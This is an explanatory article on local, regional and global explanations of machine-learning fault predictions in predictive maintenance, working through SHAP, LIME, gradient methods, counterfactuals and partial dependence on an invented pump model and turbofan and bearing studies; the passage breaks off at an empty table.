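# Local and Global Explanations of Machine-Learning Fault Predictions in Safety-Critical Maintenance

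## What is the difference between explaining one fault prediction and explaining the whole model?

Prognostics and health management (PHM) is the discipline of detecting, diagnosing and forecasting equipment degradation to plan maintenance. It is mainly used for predictive maintenance, in which operators schedule work based on the predicted condition of equipment rather than at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. Airlines, railways, wind farms and steel plants practise predictive maintenance. Many of the predictions now come from machine-learning models, which learn from past data how sensor readings relate to faults.

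Few people can follow how such a model gets from thousands of readings to an alarm, so researchers have developed methods of explaining it. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as today's alarm for a particular compressor. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs, or over a whole fleet, including which readings it generally relies on.

### What a maintenance model receives and returns

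*Overview of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic and Health Management* (Mohd Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2021) describes three PHM tasks. Anomaly detection looks for patterns that depart from normal behaviour. Diagnosis classifies a fault and, as far as possible, finds its cause. Prognosis estimates the remaining useful life (RUL), the operating time or number of cycles left before an item fails. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey by Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), treats these as standard machine-learning problems, with anomaly detection as a yes-or-no classification, diagnosis as a choice among several classes, and prognosis as the prediction of a number.

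A position paper with the same main title, by Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), distinguishes between anomalies, faults and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. An anomaly is any significant departure from normal. A fault is a departure beyond what the specification permits, and a failure is a fault that permanently stops the system from working. Unusual use or odd external conditions can produce an anomaly in a healthy machine. After an alarm, a technician still has to locate any faulty component and judge how severe the damage is.

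The examples in the table below come from NextUnit-Bench, a set of 24 public datasets for testing models on machines that were not in their training data. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) assembled the set in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*.

| Task | What the model returns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A score or alarm for unusual behaviour | Wind turbines, machine sounds |
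| Diagnosis | A fault class | Gearboxes (five classes), rolling bearings (four) |
| Prognosis | RUL, or a warning of failure within a set time | Turbofan engines (RUL), hard disks (seven-day warning) |

The seven-day warning is hard to place in any such table because Pashami and colleagues treat failure prediction within a fixed horizon as a special case of RUL estimation, while Mohd Nor and colleagues count it as diagnosis.

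Fault prediction for aircraft uses several kinds of data. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, a 2025 Boeing paper by Sindewald, Latini and Rice, discusses how to manage a catalogue of thousands of alerts. Some alerts run on snapshots that the aircraft sends by satellite during the flight. Others need the full flight recording, typically one sample per second, which takes a day or two to transmit and process. Engineers then use records of removed components and logbook entries to help judge whether an alert was useful. One alert for the 737 MAX monitors a valve that controls cooling air and detects a seal that is starting to tear before the fault turns on a maintenance light.

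Researchers usually reshape such data before giving it to a model. In the turbofan experiment of *C-SHAP for time series* (2025), each input is a window of 100 operating cycles from a simulated engine, and the target is the number of cycles until breakdown. For bearings, the input is often a frequency spectrum or a few statistics computed from the vibration signal. This choice limits every later explanation, because explanations usually assign scores to the inputs the model received. In *CARLE* (2025), a study of bearing life, the top-scoring inputs early in the degradation were measures of how much the vibration varies and how heavy the tails of its distribution are. The researchers needed their own knowledge of bearings to interpret those as small surface defects on the raceway.

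AI agents increasingly write predictive models. Chen and colleagues gave general-purpose agents two hours per task to build a predictor, then tested it on machines withheld from the agents. On four of the datasets, they also made 30 implementations of 20 published methods, and only 6 beat the design by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent. A plant may soon run a predictor that nobody on its staff or at its supplier wrote line by line.

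### A pump as an example

An invented model, small enough to write on one line, makes the two kinds of question concrete. It scores a pump's chance of failing within 30 days, in percent:

score = 2 + 10V + 4T + 30VD

V equals 1 when vibration is high and 0 otherwise. T and D work the same way for high temperature and debris in the oil. Every pump starts at 2 points. High vibration adds 10 points and high temperature adds 4, whatever the other readings. The last term multiplies V by D, so debris adds 30 points only when vibration is also high. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

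Suppose one pump shows all three signs, and the model gives it a score of 46%. The technician who has to open the pump cares about a local question, which is how much of that score comes from vibration, temperature and debris respectively. The engineer deciding whether oil sampling is worth its cost cares about a global question, which is how much the model relies on oil debris across all the pumps it serves. The full formula doesn't settle either question, because the 30 points belong to vibration and debris jointly and somebody has to decide how to divide them.

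### Two definitions

The most common form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) express the local–global distinction in symbols in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Let the model have q inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_q).

- A global attribution is a vector **e** = (e₁, …, e_q). It depends on the model only.
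- A local attribution is a vector **e**(x) = (e₁(x), …, e_q(x)). It depends on the model and also on the particular input x.

For the pump model, q is 3. A local method produces three numbers for each pump on each day, and these change if the pump's vibration drops the next day. A global method produces three numbers for the whole model, which under this definition stay the same until someone retrains it.

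Besides attribution, an explanation can be a simple model that imitates the complex one. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the complex one well over a task-relevant region of inputs, such as the inputs on which people intend to use it. A local explanation has to approximate the complex model well only for inputs within a distance r of one input x\*.

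On this definition, local and global explanations differ in the size of the region they cover. Suppose the distance between two pumps is the number of signs on which they differ. For the pump with all three signs, the ball of radius r = 1 contains four of the eight possible states, namely the pump's own state and the three with one sign switched off. With r = 3 it contains all eight, so the "local" explanation has to fit the entire model. Anyone who reports a local explanation of this kind should therefore state its radius.

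Written rationales from language models are a newer kind of output that looks like a local explanation but may not be one. In *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), a language model predicts a turbofan's remaining useful life and gives reasons, such as the absence of visible degradation. The researchers inspected some of the rationales and found them broadly consistent with the plotted data. That consistency doesn't establish that the stated reasons produced the prediction, which a local explanation is supposed to show.

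### Global over what?

A global score does not normally "depend on the model only", because computing it means averaging over a set of cases or measuring a spread over them. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two common measures: how much the model's output varies with a given set of inputs, and how well the model predicts when it has only those inputs. Both formulas contain a probability distribution over cases, so the scores can change when the mix of machines changes, even if the model stays the same.

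In maintenance at least four sets of cases pass under the name "global".

In the widest sense, which Cummins and colleagues use, a global explanation represents the model's behaviour for any possible data point. For the pump model, that means all eight combinations of signs, including some that no pump in service has ever shown. This sense is the one to use when the concern is a rare combination.

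Mohd Nor and colleagues, by contrast, take "global" to mean the whole dataset, which in practice means the recorded fleet. The two readings can give very different pictures of what matters. If only two pumps in a hundred had ever had debris in their oil, debris would look unimportant when averaged over that fleet, although it belongs to the largest term in the formula. *CARLE* falls under this second reading because it aggregates local explanations to get its global picture.

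Sometimes an explanation covers a single fault class and shows what its cases have in common. For this, Pashami and colleagues suggest prototypes, which are representative examples of each fault type whose values show the fault's signature.

An explanation can also cover one machine's whole life. Cummins and colleagues describe a turbofan study in which Protopapadakis and colleagues compared an explanation from early in an engine's life with one from late in it. For failures, the highest-scoring inputs matched the physical fault, but the method had more trouble identifying which inputs mattered in stretches of data without a fault. An engine specialist might well call an explanation of an engine's whole life global because it covers a great many predictions, while a fleet manager would not because it covers only one engine.

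Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) argue in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that the two scopes are compatible. One can work upwards from single cases to groups and then to the whole model, they say, and anyone who understands the whole model can explain a single prediction. The second claim is true of a complete formula like the pump's, but not of a list of global scores. A technician who knows only that debris ranks low across the fleet can't explain the prediction for a pump that has debris in its oil.

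### Regional explanations

A regional explanation covers more than one prediction but less than the whole model. It describes how the model behaves within one part of its input space, such as one operating mode. *VINE* (2019) proposed the category and treats regional explanations as exceptions to a global rule, which holds unless a case falls into a particular cluster. Herbinger and colleagues make the idea precise by dividing the input space into regions that don't overlap and computing the usual attributions separately inside each.

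A toy model, 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, shows how a global average can hide an input that matters in every case. X₂ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The effect of X₁ is 3X₁ when X₂ is +1 and −3X₁ when X₂ is −1, so averaged over all cases, X₁ on its own has an effect of zero.

The same problem occurs in real equipment. Pashami and colleagues compare engine temperatures in heavy vehicles by measuring the distance between their distributions. A vehicle with a misaligned cylinder was 0.058 away from a healthy fleet under one set of operating conditions, but only 0.002 away from a healthy fleet under another. The same temperatures therefore point to a fault in one operating mode and to normal running in the other. For a model trained on such data, the global statement "temperature is important" would be correct but not very useful, because it leaves out the operating mode.

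Regions can be defined by something other than operating modes. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) notes that they often take the form of rules, with the "if" part of each rule defining the region. The method in *Regional Explanations* (2026) instead groups cases with similar importance scores, so two machines in the same group can have quite different readings.

### Scope is separate from readability

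Whether an explanation is local or global is separate from whether people can read the model directly. An inherently interpretable model's own structure, such as rules or a short formula, serves as its explanation. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that nobody can read. Both kinds of model can have local and global explanations. *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023) uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, to report local attributions for the same sample under a neural network and three more readable models, including a decision tree.

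In that study the cycle count, in effect the age of the item, had a large influence on the predicted RUL. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) deliberately excludes engine age from its readable model, which computes its answer from 13 numbers. The paper argues that when every engine in the data runs until it fails, a model can score well from age alone, without detecting degradation. A local explanation that credits the cycle count may therefore be accurate about one prediction without showing whether the model detects wear. Finding that out requires looking across many engines, including some that wore out unusually early or late.

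Cummins and colleagues found 102 articles on explainable predictive maintenance, with slightly more using post hoc methods than interpretable models. Work on prognosis leaned towards post hoc methods, and diagnosis towards interpretable models. Pashami and colleagues complain that there are too few honest comparisons between the two approaches. In the benchmark results of Chen and colleagues, the strongest agent's designs kept most of their value without neural networks, ensembles or specialised packages. That indirectly weakens the case for assuming that an accurate maintenance model must be opaque, though a program without a neural network can still be hard to read.

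Explanation methods also differ in whether they depend on the type of model. Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Examples are the general form of SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model near a single input. Model-specific methods use the internal structure of one type of model, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a decision tree. Carrillo and colleagues point out that because model-agnostic methods rely on a sample of inputs and outputs, their explanations vary somewhat with the sample drawn.

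## How is a single fault prediction explained?

The invented pump model, score = 2 + 10V + 4T + 30VD, gives 42% for a pump with high vibration (V = 1), normal temperature (T = 0) and debris in its oil (D = 1). A healthy pump, with all three inputs at 0, scores 2%. Most local explanation methods divide this 40-point difference among the inputs. Counterfactual methods instead search for a change to the inputs that would lower the score.

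### Shapley values and SHAP

One way to divide the difference is to start from the healthy pump and switch its readings to the faulty pump's values one at a time. If vibration is switched first, the score rises from 2 to 12, and debris then raises it to 42, so vibration adds 10 points and debris adds 30. If debris is switched first, the score stays at 2, because debris affects the score only when vibration is high, and vibration then adds all 40 points.

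The Shapley value averages over every possible order, because neither order is more correct. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Vibration gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and debris gets (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. Temperature gets 0, since it is the same in both pumps.

For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

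The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

SHAP applies this formula to machine-learning models. These models usually can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP draws values for the inputs outside S from a background dataset and averages the model's outputs, as Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *CS-SHAP* (2025).

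The scores always add up to the prediction, a property known as additivity or local accuracy:

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

φ₀ is the average output over the background data. If the background is a single healthy pump, the sum is 42 = 2 + 25 + 0 + 15. Additivity makes the result easy to draw as a series of steps, but it doesn't make the division a physical fact. Shapley averaging simply splits the 30 joint points in half. An engineer who knows that one worn part is producing both the debris and the vibration might see no sense in dividing them at all.

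Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs, or 2ⁿ evaluations for n inputs. The pump example, with three inputs, needs 8. In *To Trust or Not*, Cohen, Byon and Huan (2023) explained an RUL model with 129 inputs, which would need about 7 × 10³⁸ evaluations, so they estimated the values from randomly sampled orderings of the inputs. On a laptop, 30 repetitions took about 3 minutes with 10 samples per estimate and 30 minutes with 100. The larger sample reduced the standard deviation of the reconstructed prediction from 5.4 flight cycles to 1.8. Faster approximations exist, and *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) tests one on recordings from healthy bearings and from bearings with faults in the inner race, outer race or ball.

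That RUL study used data from turbofan engines simulated under realistic flight conditions, and its model was a small neural network that received statistics such as the mean and maximum of each signal per flight. For one engine near the end of its life, the inputs with the three largest scores were the mean pressure at the low-pressure turbine outlet, the mean throttle setting and the upper quartile of altitude. The last two describe how the aircraft flew rather than the engine's condition. Cohen and colleagues ask whether anyone should trust a model that depends so heavily on inputs that may not cause the degradation. The throttle score could be legitimate, since hard flying does wear engines, but the throttle setting may only correlate with short remaining life in this small simulated fleet, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

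### The baseline

An explanation compares the prediction with a reference called the baseline. Changing the baseline can completely change the explanation's scores, even for the same pump and model. The table gives the Shapley values for the pump that scores 42.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Vibration | Temperature | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump | 2 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Same pump last week (high vibration, clean oil) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
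| Pump running hot, otherwise healthy | 6 | 25 | −4 | 15 |
| Equal mix of the healthy pump and last week's pump | 7 | 12.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. The first row shows why this pump is at greater risk than a healthy one. The second shows what has changed since last week, so vibration contributes zero because it was already high then. A technician who mistook the second row for the first could conclude that the vibration was harmless, although the score would drop to 2 without it.

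In the third row, a normal temperature has a negative score because the comparison pump was hot. With a background dataset, as in the last row, SHAP averages the scores it would give if it compared the pump with each member of the dataset separately.

Software often uses the training data as the background. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) did this with C-MAPSS, a widely used set of NASA turbofan simulations. One engine component had 151 cycles left, and the model predicted 148.35. SHAP explained the gap between that prediction and the model's average output over the training data. Those data run from an engine's first cycles to its failure, so the average covers both new engines and engines near failure. A sensor that raises the prediction above this average may still be reading worse than it would on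 a new engine.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recommends a baseline of healthy operation at the same speed and load. Otherwise, the scores combine the effect of the fault with the effects of changes in speed and load. This is a good default for diagnosis, but a planner who wants to know why an alarm appeared overnight needs a baseline of yesterday's readings from the same machine. A display that omits the baseline is incomplete, because the scores explain only how the current readings differ from it.

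### LIME

Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz (2025), in *DiffLIME*, set out the steps by which LIME fits its simple model in the neighbourhood of an input.

1. Make altered copies of the input x, typically by adding a little random noise to each reading.
2. Run the complex model f on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to x, for instance with exp(−distance / σ). A small σ gives distant copies almost no weight.
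4. Fit a simple model g, such as a linear one, that minimises the weighted sum of the squared differences between f and g.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the pump, the altered copies can be the eight possible combinations of signs, and the distance is the number of signs on which a copy differs from the pump. The fitted coefficients then depend on σ.

| Width of the neighbourhood | Vibration | Temperature | Debris |
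|---|---|---|---|
| σ close to 0 | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| σ = 1 | 31.9 | 4 | 21.9 |
| σ very large | 25 | 4 | 15 |

These numbers are slopes, not shares of the score. This pump isn't hot, but temperature has a slope of 4 because heat would add 4 points. The slopes for vibration and debris in the first row total 70, more than the 40 points to be explained. Both are correct, since removing the vibration alone would cut the score by 40 and removing the debris alone would cut it by 30. As σ grows, the fit includes states less like this pump's, such as those without vibration, where debris makes no difference, and both slopes shrink.

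Khan and colleagues also ran LIME on their turbofan prediction. According to LIME's scores, one of the readings that lowered the predicted life was a fan-inlet temperature at or below 518.67 °R (15 °C), which they interpret as a sign that the component was not in good condition. But this sensor measures the air entering the engine, and 15 °C is the standard air temperature at sea level, so the reading can't be a symptom of wear. Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, dropped the same sensor from their C-MAPSS data because it provided no useful input. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model or LIME's fit produced it.

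LIME also has trouble with vibration recordings. A quarter of a second can contain 16,000 samples, and adding independent noise to each one destroys the rhythm that carries the information about the fault. LIME then fits its simple model to the complex model's responses to signals that no machine would produce. Solis-Martin and colleagues instead generate the copies with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic signals. The model is conditioned on features of the original recording, such as its frequencies and envelope. On several rotating-machinery datasets, this gave more coherent and more stable explanations than ordinary LIME. The method requires a second neural network, trained on synthetic signals, and any unrealistic patterns in the vibrations it generates will affect the explanations.

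### Gradients and activation maps

Gradient methods, unlike LIME and SHAP, use a model's internal structure. They calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes. If the pump's signs could take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes for this pump would be 10 + 30D = 40 for vibration and 30V = 30 for debris. LIME gives the same values for a very narrow neighbourhood.

Integrated Gradients, one of the most widely used methods of this kind, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input:

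score for input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for input i between b and x

Here b is the baseline. V and D rise together from 0 to 1 along the line from the healthy pump to the faulty one. The slope for vibration climbs from 10 to 40 and averages 25, while the slope for debris climbs from 0 to 30 and averages 15. The result matches the Shapley values for this formula but may not match them for others. A neural network can compute the slopes for all its inputs in one backward pass, so the method takes one pass per step along the line instead of evaluating an enormous number of subsets. It requires a model with usable slopes, which rules out decision trees because their output jumps at each cut-off and is flat in between.

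Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a recording to detect patterns. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a strip of values Aₖ(t), high wherever its pattern occurs. For each fault class the network averages every strip over time, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ and adds up the results. CAM leaves out the averaging, which keeps the information about time:

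M(t) = Σ wₖ Aₖ(t)

Plotting M(t) over the signal gives a heat map of the moments that supported the diagnosis. Grad-CAM, a common variant, derives the weights from gradients, so it also works on networks with different final layers.

A heat map normally takes one forward and one backward pass, so it needs much less computation than SHAP. However, its resolution is low because the last layer has far fewer positions than the recording has samples. If 20 positions cover a quarter of a second, each spans 12.5 milliseconds, which is longer than the gap between impacts in many damaged bearings. Software stretches the map to fit the recording, and Tang and colleagues warn that this can produce maps that look plausible but do not reflect what the network computed.

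### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. For an alarm, the desired output is usually "healthy". Andringa and colleagues define the counterfactual c for an input x and a desired output y as

c = the input that minimises loss(f(c), y) + |x − c|

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving far from the actual readings.

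Suppose the pump's operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20%. Clean oil would lower the score to 12% and normal vibration would lower it to 2%, so changing either sign alone cancels the alarm. Both options change only one sign, so the number of changes is no reason to prefer either. Pashami and colleagues see this as a difficulty for maintenance, because a technician who wants to know which component to replace may get several answers, and which one is listed first depends on how the software measures distance. They add that a counterfactual may describe a state the machine can't physically be in.

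A counterfactual identifies a change in the readings that alters the prediction, but many readings are only symptoms of a fault. The technician could achieve "clean oil" by changing the oil, which would stop the alarm while whatever had been shedding metal into the oil went on wearing. Andringa and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual could reveal that a 1 °F rise in temperature after maintenance had extended an engine's life by 30 cycles, but it could show only that the model predicts 30 more cycles when that reading is 1 °F higher. The prediction would rise by just as much if sensor drift had caused the higher reading.

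*Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the changes counterfactuals suggest for anomaly alarms are not always feasible. It proposes using counterfactuals as a starting point for what-if analysis, in which the engineer tries other changes on the model.

Another approach is to decide in advance which inputs may change. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into editable ones, such as activity counters, and fixed ones, such as the weather. The user chooses a target, for instance a 20% longer predicted life. The method adjusts the editable inputs until the prediction reaches the target, with penalties for large changes, abrupt jumps over time and straying from the training data. It then restores the adjusted inputs one by one, starting with those it changed least, and keeps each original value that leaves the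 prediction on target.

In one example, a Scania truck had a predicted life of 77 cycles and a target of about 93. Altering three of its eight editable counters over the last 20 readouts raised the prediction to 97. Few trucks in the study reached their target with so few changes. The method reached a target of 5% more life for 38% of the cases and a target of 50% more for 15%, and on average it altered at least 84% of the editable counters. For one set of simulated engines, it reached the 5% and 10% targets in 92% of cases but never reached the 50% target.

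Karazian and colleagues want drivers and planners to use these results to get a weakening vehicle through its day's work. But the counters record past activity, so using the counterfactual as advice assumes that driving differently tomorrow would have the effect the model associates with having driven differently last month. The experiments measured whether the predicted life increased, but not whether any truck lasted longer.

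### What time adds

The pump model uses three readings taken at one moment. RUL models usually take a window of readings from several sensors, so an attribution has to specify both the sensor and the time. The turbofan model of Andringa and colleagues takes readings from 14 sensors over 30 cycles, which makes 420 inputs that can each be scored. Adding up the scores by sensor or by cycle shows how much each sensor or cycle mattered.

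SHAP can also treat a sensor's whole history as one input from the start, instead of scoring each reading and then adding up the scores for each sensor. Evaluating all 16,384 subsets of 14 sensors is feasible, unlike evaluating the 2⁴²⁰ subsets of 420 separate readings. But the two methods can disagree. If a term in the model combines two readings from sensor A with one from sensor B, dividing the credit equally among the three readings gives A two-thirds, while dividing it equally between the two sensors gives A half.

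*C-SHAP for time series* attributes a prediction to higher-level patterns over time rather than to individual readings. The model in its turbofan experiment needs a window of 100 cycles, so the researchers had to discard every shorter test run. An engine early in its life would get neither a prediction nor an explanation from such a model.

When a 30-cycle window moves forward one cycle at a time, each window shares 29 cycles with the one before it, and a single reading can appear in up to 30 windows. Each window's explanation scores that reading separately, so the temperature at cycle 150 can have up to 30 importance scores.

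Andringa and colleagues used the overlap between neighbouring windows to check whether their explanations agreed. They computed counterfactuals that would raise or lower the predicted life by 10 cycles, then plotted those from neighbouring windows on the same sensor trace. The counterfactuals became less uncertain as engines approached failure, which the researchers attribute to clearer signs of degradation. If that pattern is general, the explanations are least certain early on, when there is most time to act on them. The counterfactual software couldn't handle sequences, so the researchers flattened each window into a row of 420 numbers and took extra steps to make a change at one cycle carry forward to later ones.

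Explanations also change as a machine degrades, sometimes in misleading ways. Last week, the pump scored 10 points higher than a healthy pump, and all 10 were attributed to vibration. This week, 25 points are attributed to vibration, although the vibration reading hasn't changed. The extra 15 are vibration's half of the interaction term it shares with debris. A technician tracking the vibration score would see it more than double and might look for a bearing that had suddenly worsened, when the only change is in the oil. Plotting the raw readings beside the scores would prevent that mistake.

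### Checking an attribution against a bearing's fault frequency

An attribution map can score thousands of moments in a vibration recording, but these scores are hard to judge. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that there is no theoretical reference value to compare them with, so an expert typically has to inspect the map by eye. For bearings, physics can provide a reference.

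A rolling bearing has balls running between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring is cracked, every ball that passes strikes the crack, and the impacts come at a regular rate, the ball-pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO):

BPFO = (N / 2) × f × (1 − (d / D) cos θ)

N is the number of balls, f is the number of shaft revolutions per second, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and θ is the angle at which the balls touch the rings. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, f is 25, so a hypothetical bearing with nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and θ = 0 has a BPFO of 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90 Hz. At 900 revolutions per minute, its BPFO is 54 Hz. Faults in the inner ring or in a ball have their own formulas.

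Each impact makes the surrounding metal ring at a resonant frequency far above 90 Hz. In an ordinary frequency spectrum, the energy is therefore concentrated around that resonance, and the 90 Hz appears mainly as the spacing between neighbouring peaks. To recover it, engineers extract the envelope, the outline of the signal's rising and falling strength. The envelope's spectrum has peaks at 90 Hz and its multiples (180 Hz, 270 Hz and so on). The table follows Chen and colleagues' account in *CS-SHAP* of what an attribution can reveal in each representation.

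| Representation | How the fault appears | What an attribution can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal over time | Repeated impacts, often buried in noise | When the impacts occurred |
| Frequency spectrum | Side peaks around the resonance | The resonance, and indirectly the impact rate |
| Envelope spectrum | Peaks at the impact rate and its multiples | The impact rate |
| Time-frequency map | Repeated bursts at the resonance | The resonance and the timing |
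| Cyclic-spectral map | Points with two coordinates | The resonance and the impact rate together |

Many diagnostic networks take the raw signal as input, so their attributions are in the least readable of these forms. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) obtained attributions for envelope frequencies instead, without retraining the network. They put a mathematical transformation in front of it that rebuilds the raw signal from its envelope spectrum. The combined model gives the same output as before, but its inputs are now envelope frequencies, which any of the usual attribution methods can score. They then calculated what share of the total attribution fell on the BPFO and its ten harmonics, allowing a deviation of 2% because real bearings don't match the formula exactly.

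They applied this check to three networks trained on vibration data from Paderborn University. The training recordings came from healthy bearings and bearings with deliberately damaged outer rings, all running at 1,500 revolutions per minute. All three networks detected more than 99% of the faults in these data. On faults that developed through wear in accelerated lifetime tests, the convolutional network detected 96%, the recurrent network 81% and the fully connected network 64%.

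The attributions on the training data had already ranked the networks in that order. Among faults that conventional envelope analysis can also detect, the convolutional network placed the most weight on the BPFO and its harmonics, followed by the recurrent network. On one recording of a real fault, the convolutional network made the right diagnosis mainly from the spike at the BPFO. The fully connected network missed the fault, with its attribution spread over several peaks unrelated to any characteristic frequency. Three networks are a small sample for a ranking, but comparing their attributions identified the weak model before it was tested on a real fault.

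A good match at one speed does not guarantee a good match at another. At 900 revolutions per minute, a speed absent from the training data, even the convolutional network found only 58% of the faults. One possible reason is that the BPFO is proportional to shaft speed. A network that relies on a peak at 90 Hz, the BPFO at 1,500 revolutions per minute, would be using the wrong frequency at 900, where the BPFO is 54 Hz.

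Other components have reference frequencies too. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), heat maps over vibration spectra matched an expert's analysis for three kinds of fault. For a bearing fault, the most relevant frequencies were associated with the BPFO. For a gear fault, they were multiples of the tooth-meshing rate and the side peaks around them. For a shaft fault, the most relevant frequency was the running speed. The model used no particular frequency on healthy bearings and shafts, as expected without a fault signature.

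Tang and colleagues propose turning such a match into a sentence that a vibration analyst can verify, for example that the diagnosis rests mainly on a growing envelope component at the outer-ring frequency and its second harmonic. They also propose reporting the measured amplitude in physical units beside it, since attribution scores have no units and don't indicate how severe the damage is. A match also doesn't locate the fault's origin. A gearbox defect can disturb the motor current, the shaft vibration and the neighbouring bearings, and an attribution may highlight all of them without showing which came first.

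An attribution that does not match the expected fault frequency is harder to interpret than one that does. Decker and colleagues also examined faults that leave no clear peak in the envelope spectrum, which an expert using the conventional method would miss. The networks caught many of these faults, but the attributions placed little weight on the BPFO, so the networks must have been using something else in the signal. That could be a real sign of damage that engineers have not yet described, or a peculiarity of the test rig. The fault-frequency check cannot tell which, because it has no reference value for either.

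## How is the behaviour of a whole model explained?

Suppose the invented pump model, score = 2 + 10V + 4T + 30VD, is used on a fleet of 1,000 pumps. Ten have high vibration and debris in their oil, and score 42%. Another 200 run hot but show no other signs, and score 6%. The remaining 790 show no signs and score 2%. An engineer can use three methods to study what the model relies on across this fleet, but they give different results even for a model this small. The engineer can average the explanations of single predictions, change one reading throughout the fleet, or fit a simpler model to the scores.

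### Averaging SHAP values over a fleet

A popular global measure is the mean absolute SHAP value:

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σ |φⱼ(xₖ)|

Here N is the number of pumps and φⱼ(xₖ) is the SHAP value of input j for pump k. Dropping the minus signs keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out.

With a healthy pump as the baseline, each of the ten high-risk pumps gets 25 points for vibration and 15 for debris, as calculated earlier for a single pump. Each hot pump gets 4 points for temperature. The averages are:

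- temperature: 200 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.80
- vibration: 10 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.25
- debris: 10 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.15

Temperature ranks first, although none of the ten dangerous pumps is hot and all have both vibration and debris. Using the whole fleet as the baseline changes the values to 1.28, 0.50 and 0.30 but not the ranking.

An input's average importance combines the size of its effect with how often the effect occurs, so a small effect in 200 pumps can outweigh a large one in ten. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people. Many medical tests had long tails of SHAP values, so a test with low average importance could still have a large effect on the predicted risk for a few people.

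According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the default ordering by mean absolute value favours broad average impact over rare, large impact. The software can instead sort inputs by their largest absolute value, which for the pumps gives vibration 25, debris 15 and temperature 4. That ordering shows the rare failure, but each input's rank depends on a single pump, so one broken sensor could put a useless reading at the top.

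The beeswarm plot avoids the problem by drawing a dot for every prediction. In the row for vibration, 990 dots would sit at zero and ten at 25. A bar chart of the averages would show only a bar of length 0.25.

Fleet-wide SHAP requires a local explanation for every case, which used to take a lot of computing time. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues devised an algorithm that calculates the values exactly without evaluating every subset of inputs. They estimated that methods that work on any model would have needed almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data, and more than three years to include interactions between pairs of inputs.

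### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the average score after setting one reading to the same value in every pump and leaving the other readings alone:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/N) Σ f(z, the other readings of pump k)

Setting vibration to high throughout the fleet gives an average score of 13.1%, and setting it to normal gives 2.8%, a difference of 10.3 points. Ten of these points come from the term 10V. The other 0.3 comes from the interaction with debris, which adds 30 points but only for the 1% of pumps that have debris. The same calculation gives 4 points for temperature and 0.3 for debris.

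Vibration now ranks above temperature because partial dependence sets vibration to high for every pump, including the 990 where it isn't, so the rarity of high vibration no longer lowers its rank. Mean absolute SHAP measures how much each input moves the scores the fleet actually receives, which suits a planner estimating where this month's risk comes from. An engineer considering how a new source of vibration would affect the scores would want partial dependence, which measures how much the average score would change if one reading changed on every pump.

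Debris comes last on both measures. Partial dependence changes one reading at a time, and debris does nothing in a pump without vibration.

The method also evaluates pumps that don't exist. No pump in this fleet has high vibration and clean oil, but the calculation for vibration includes 990 such pumps. An alternative, the conditional or marginal plot, uses only the pumps' actual readings. The model's predictions average 42% for pumps with high vibration and 2.8% for the others, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. The difference for debris is identical because the same ten pumps have both signs.

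| Measure | Vibration | Temperature | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|
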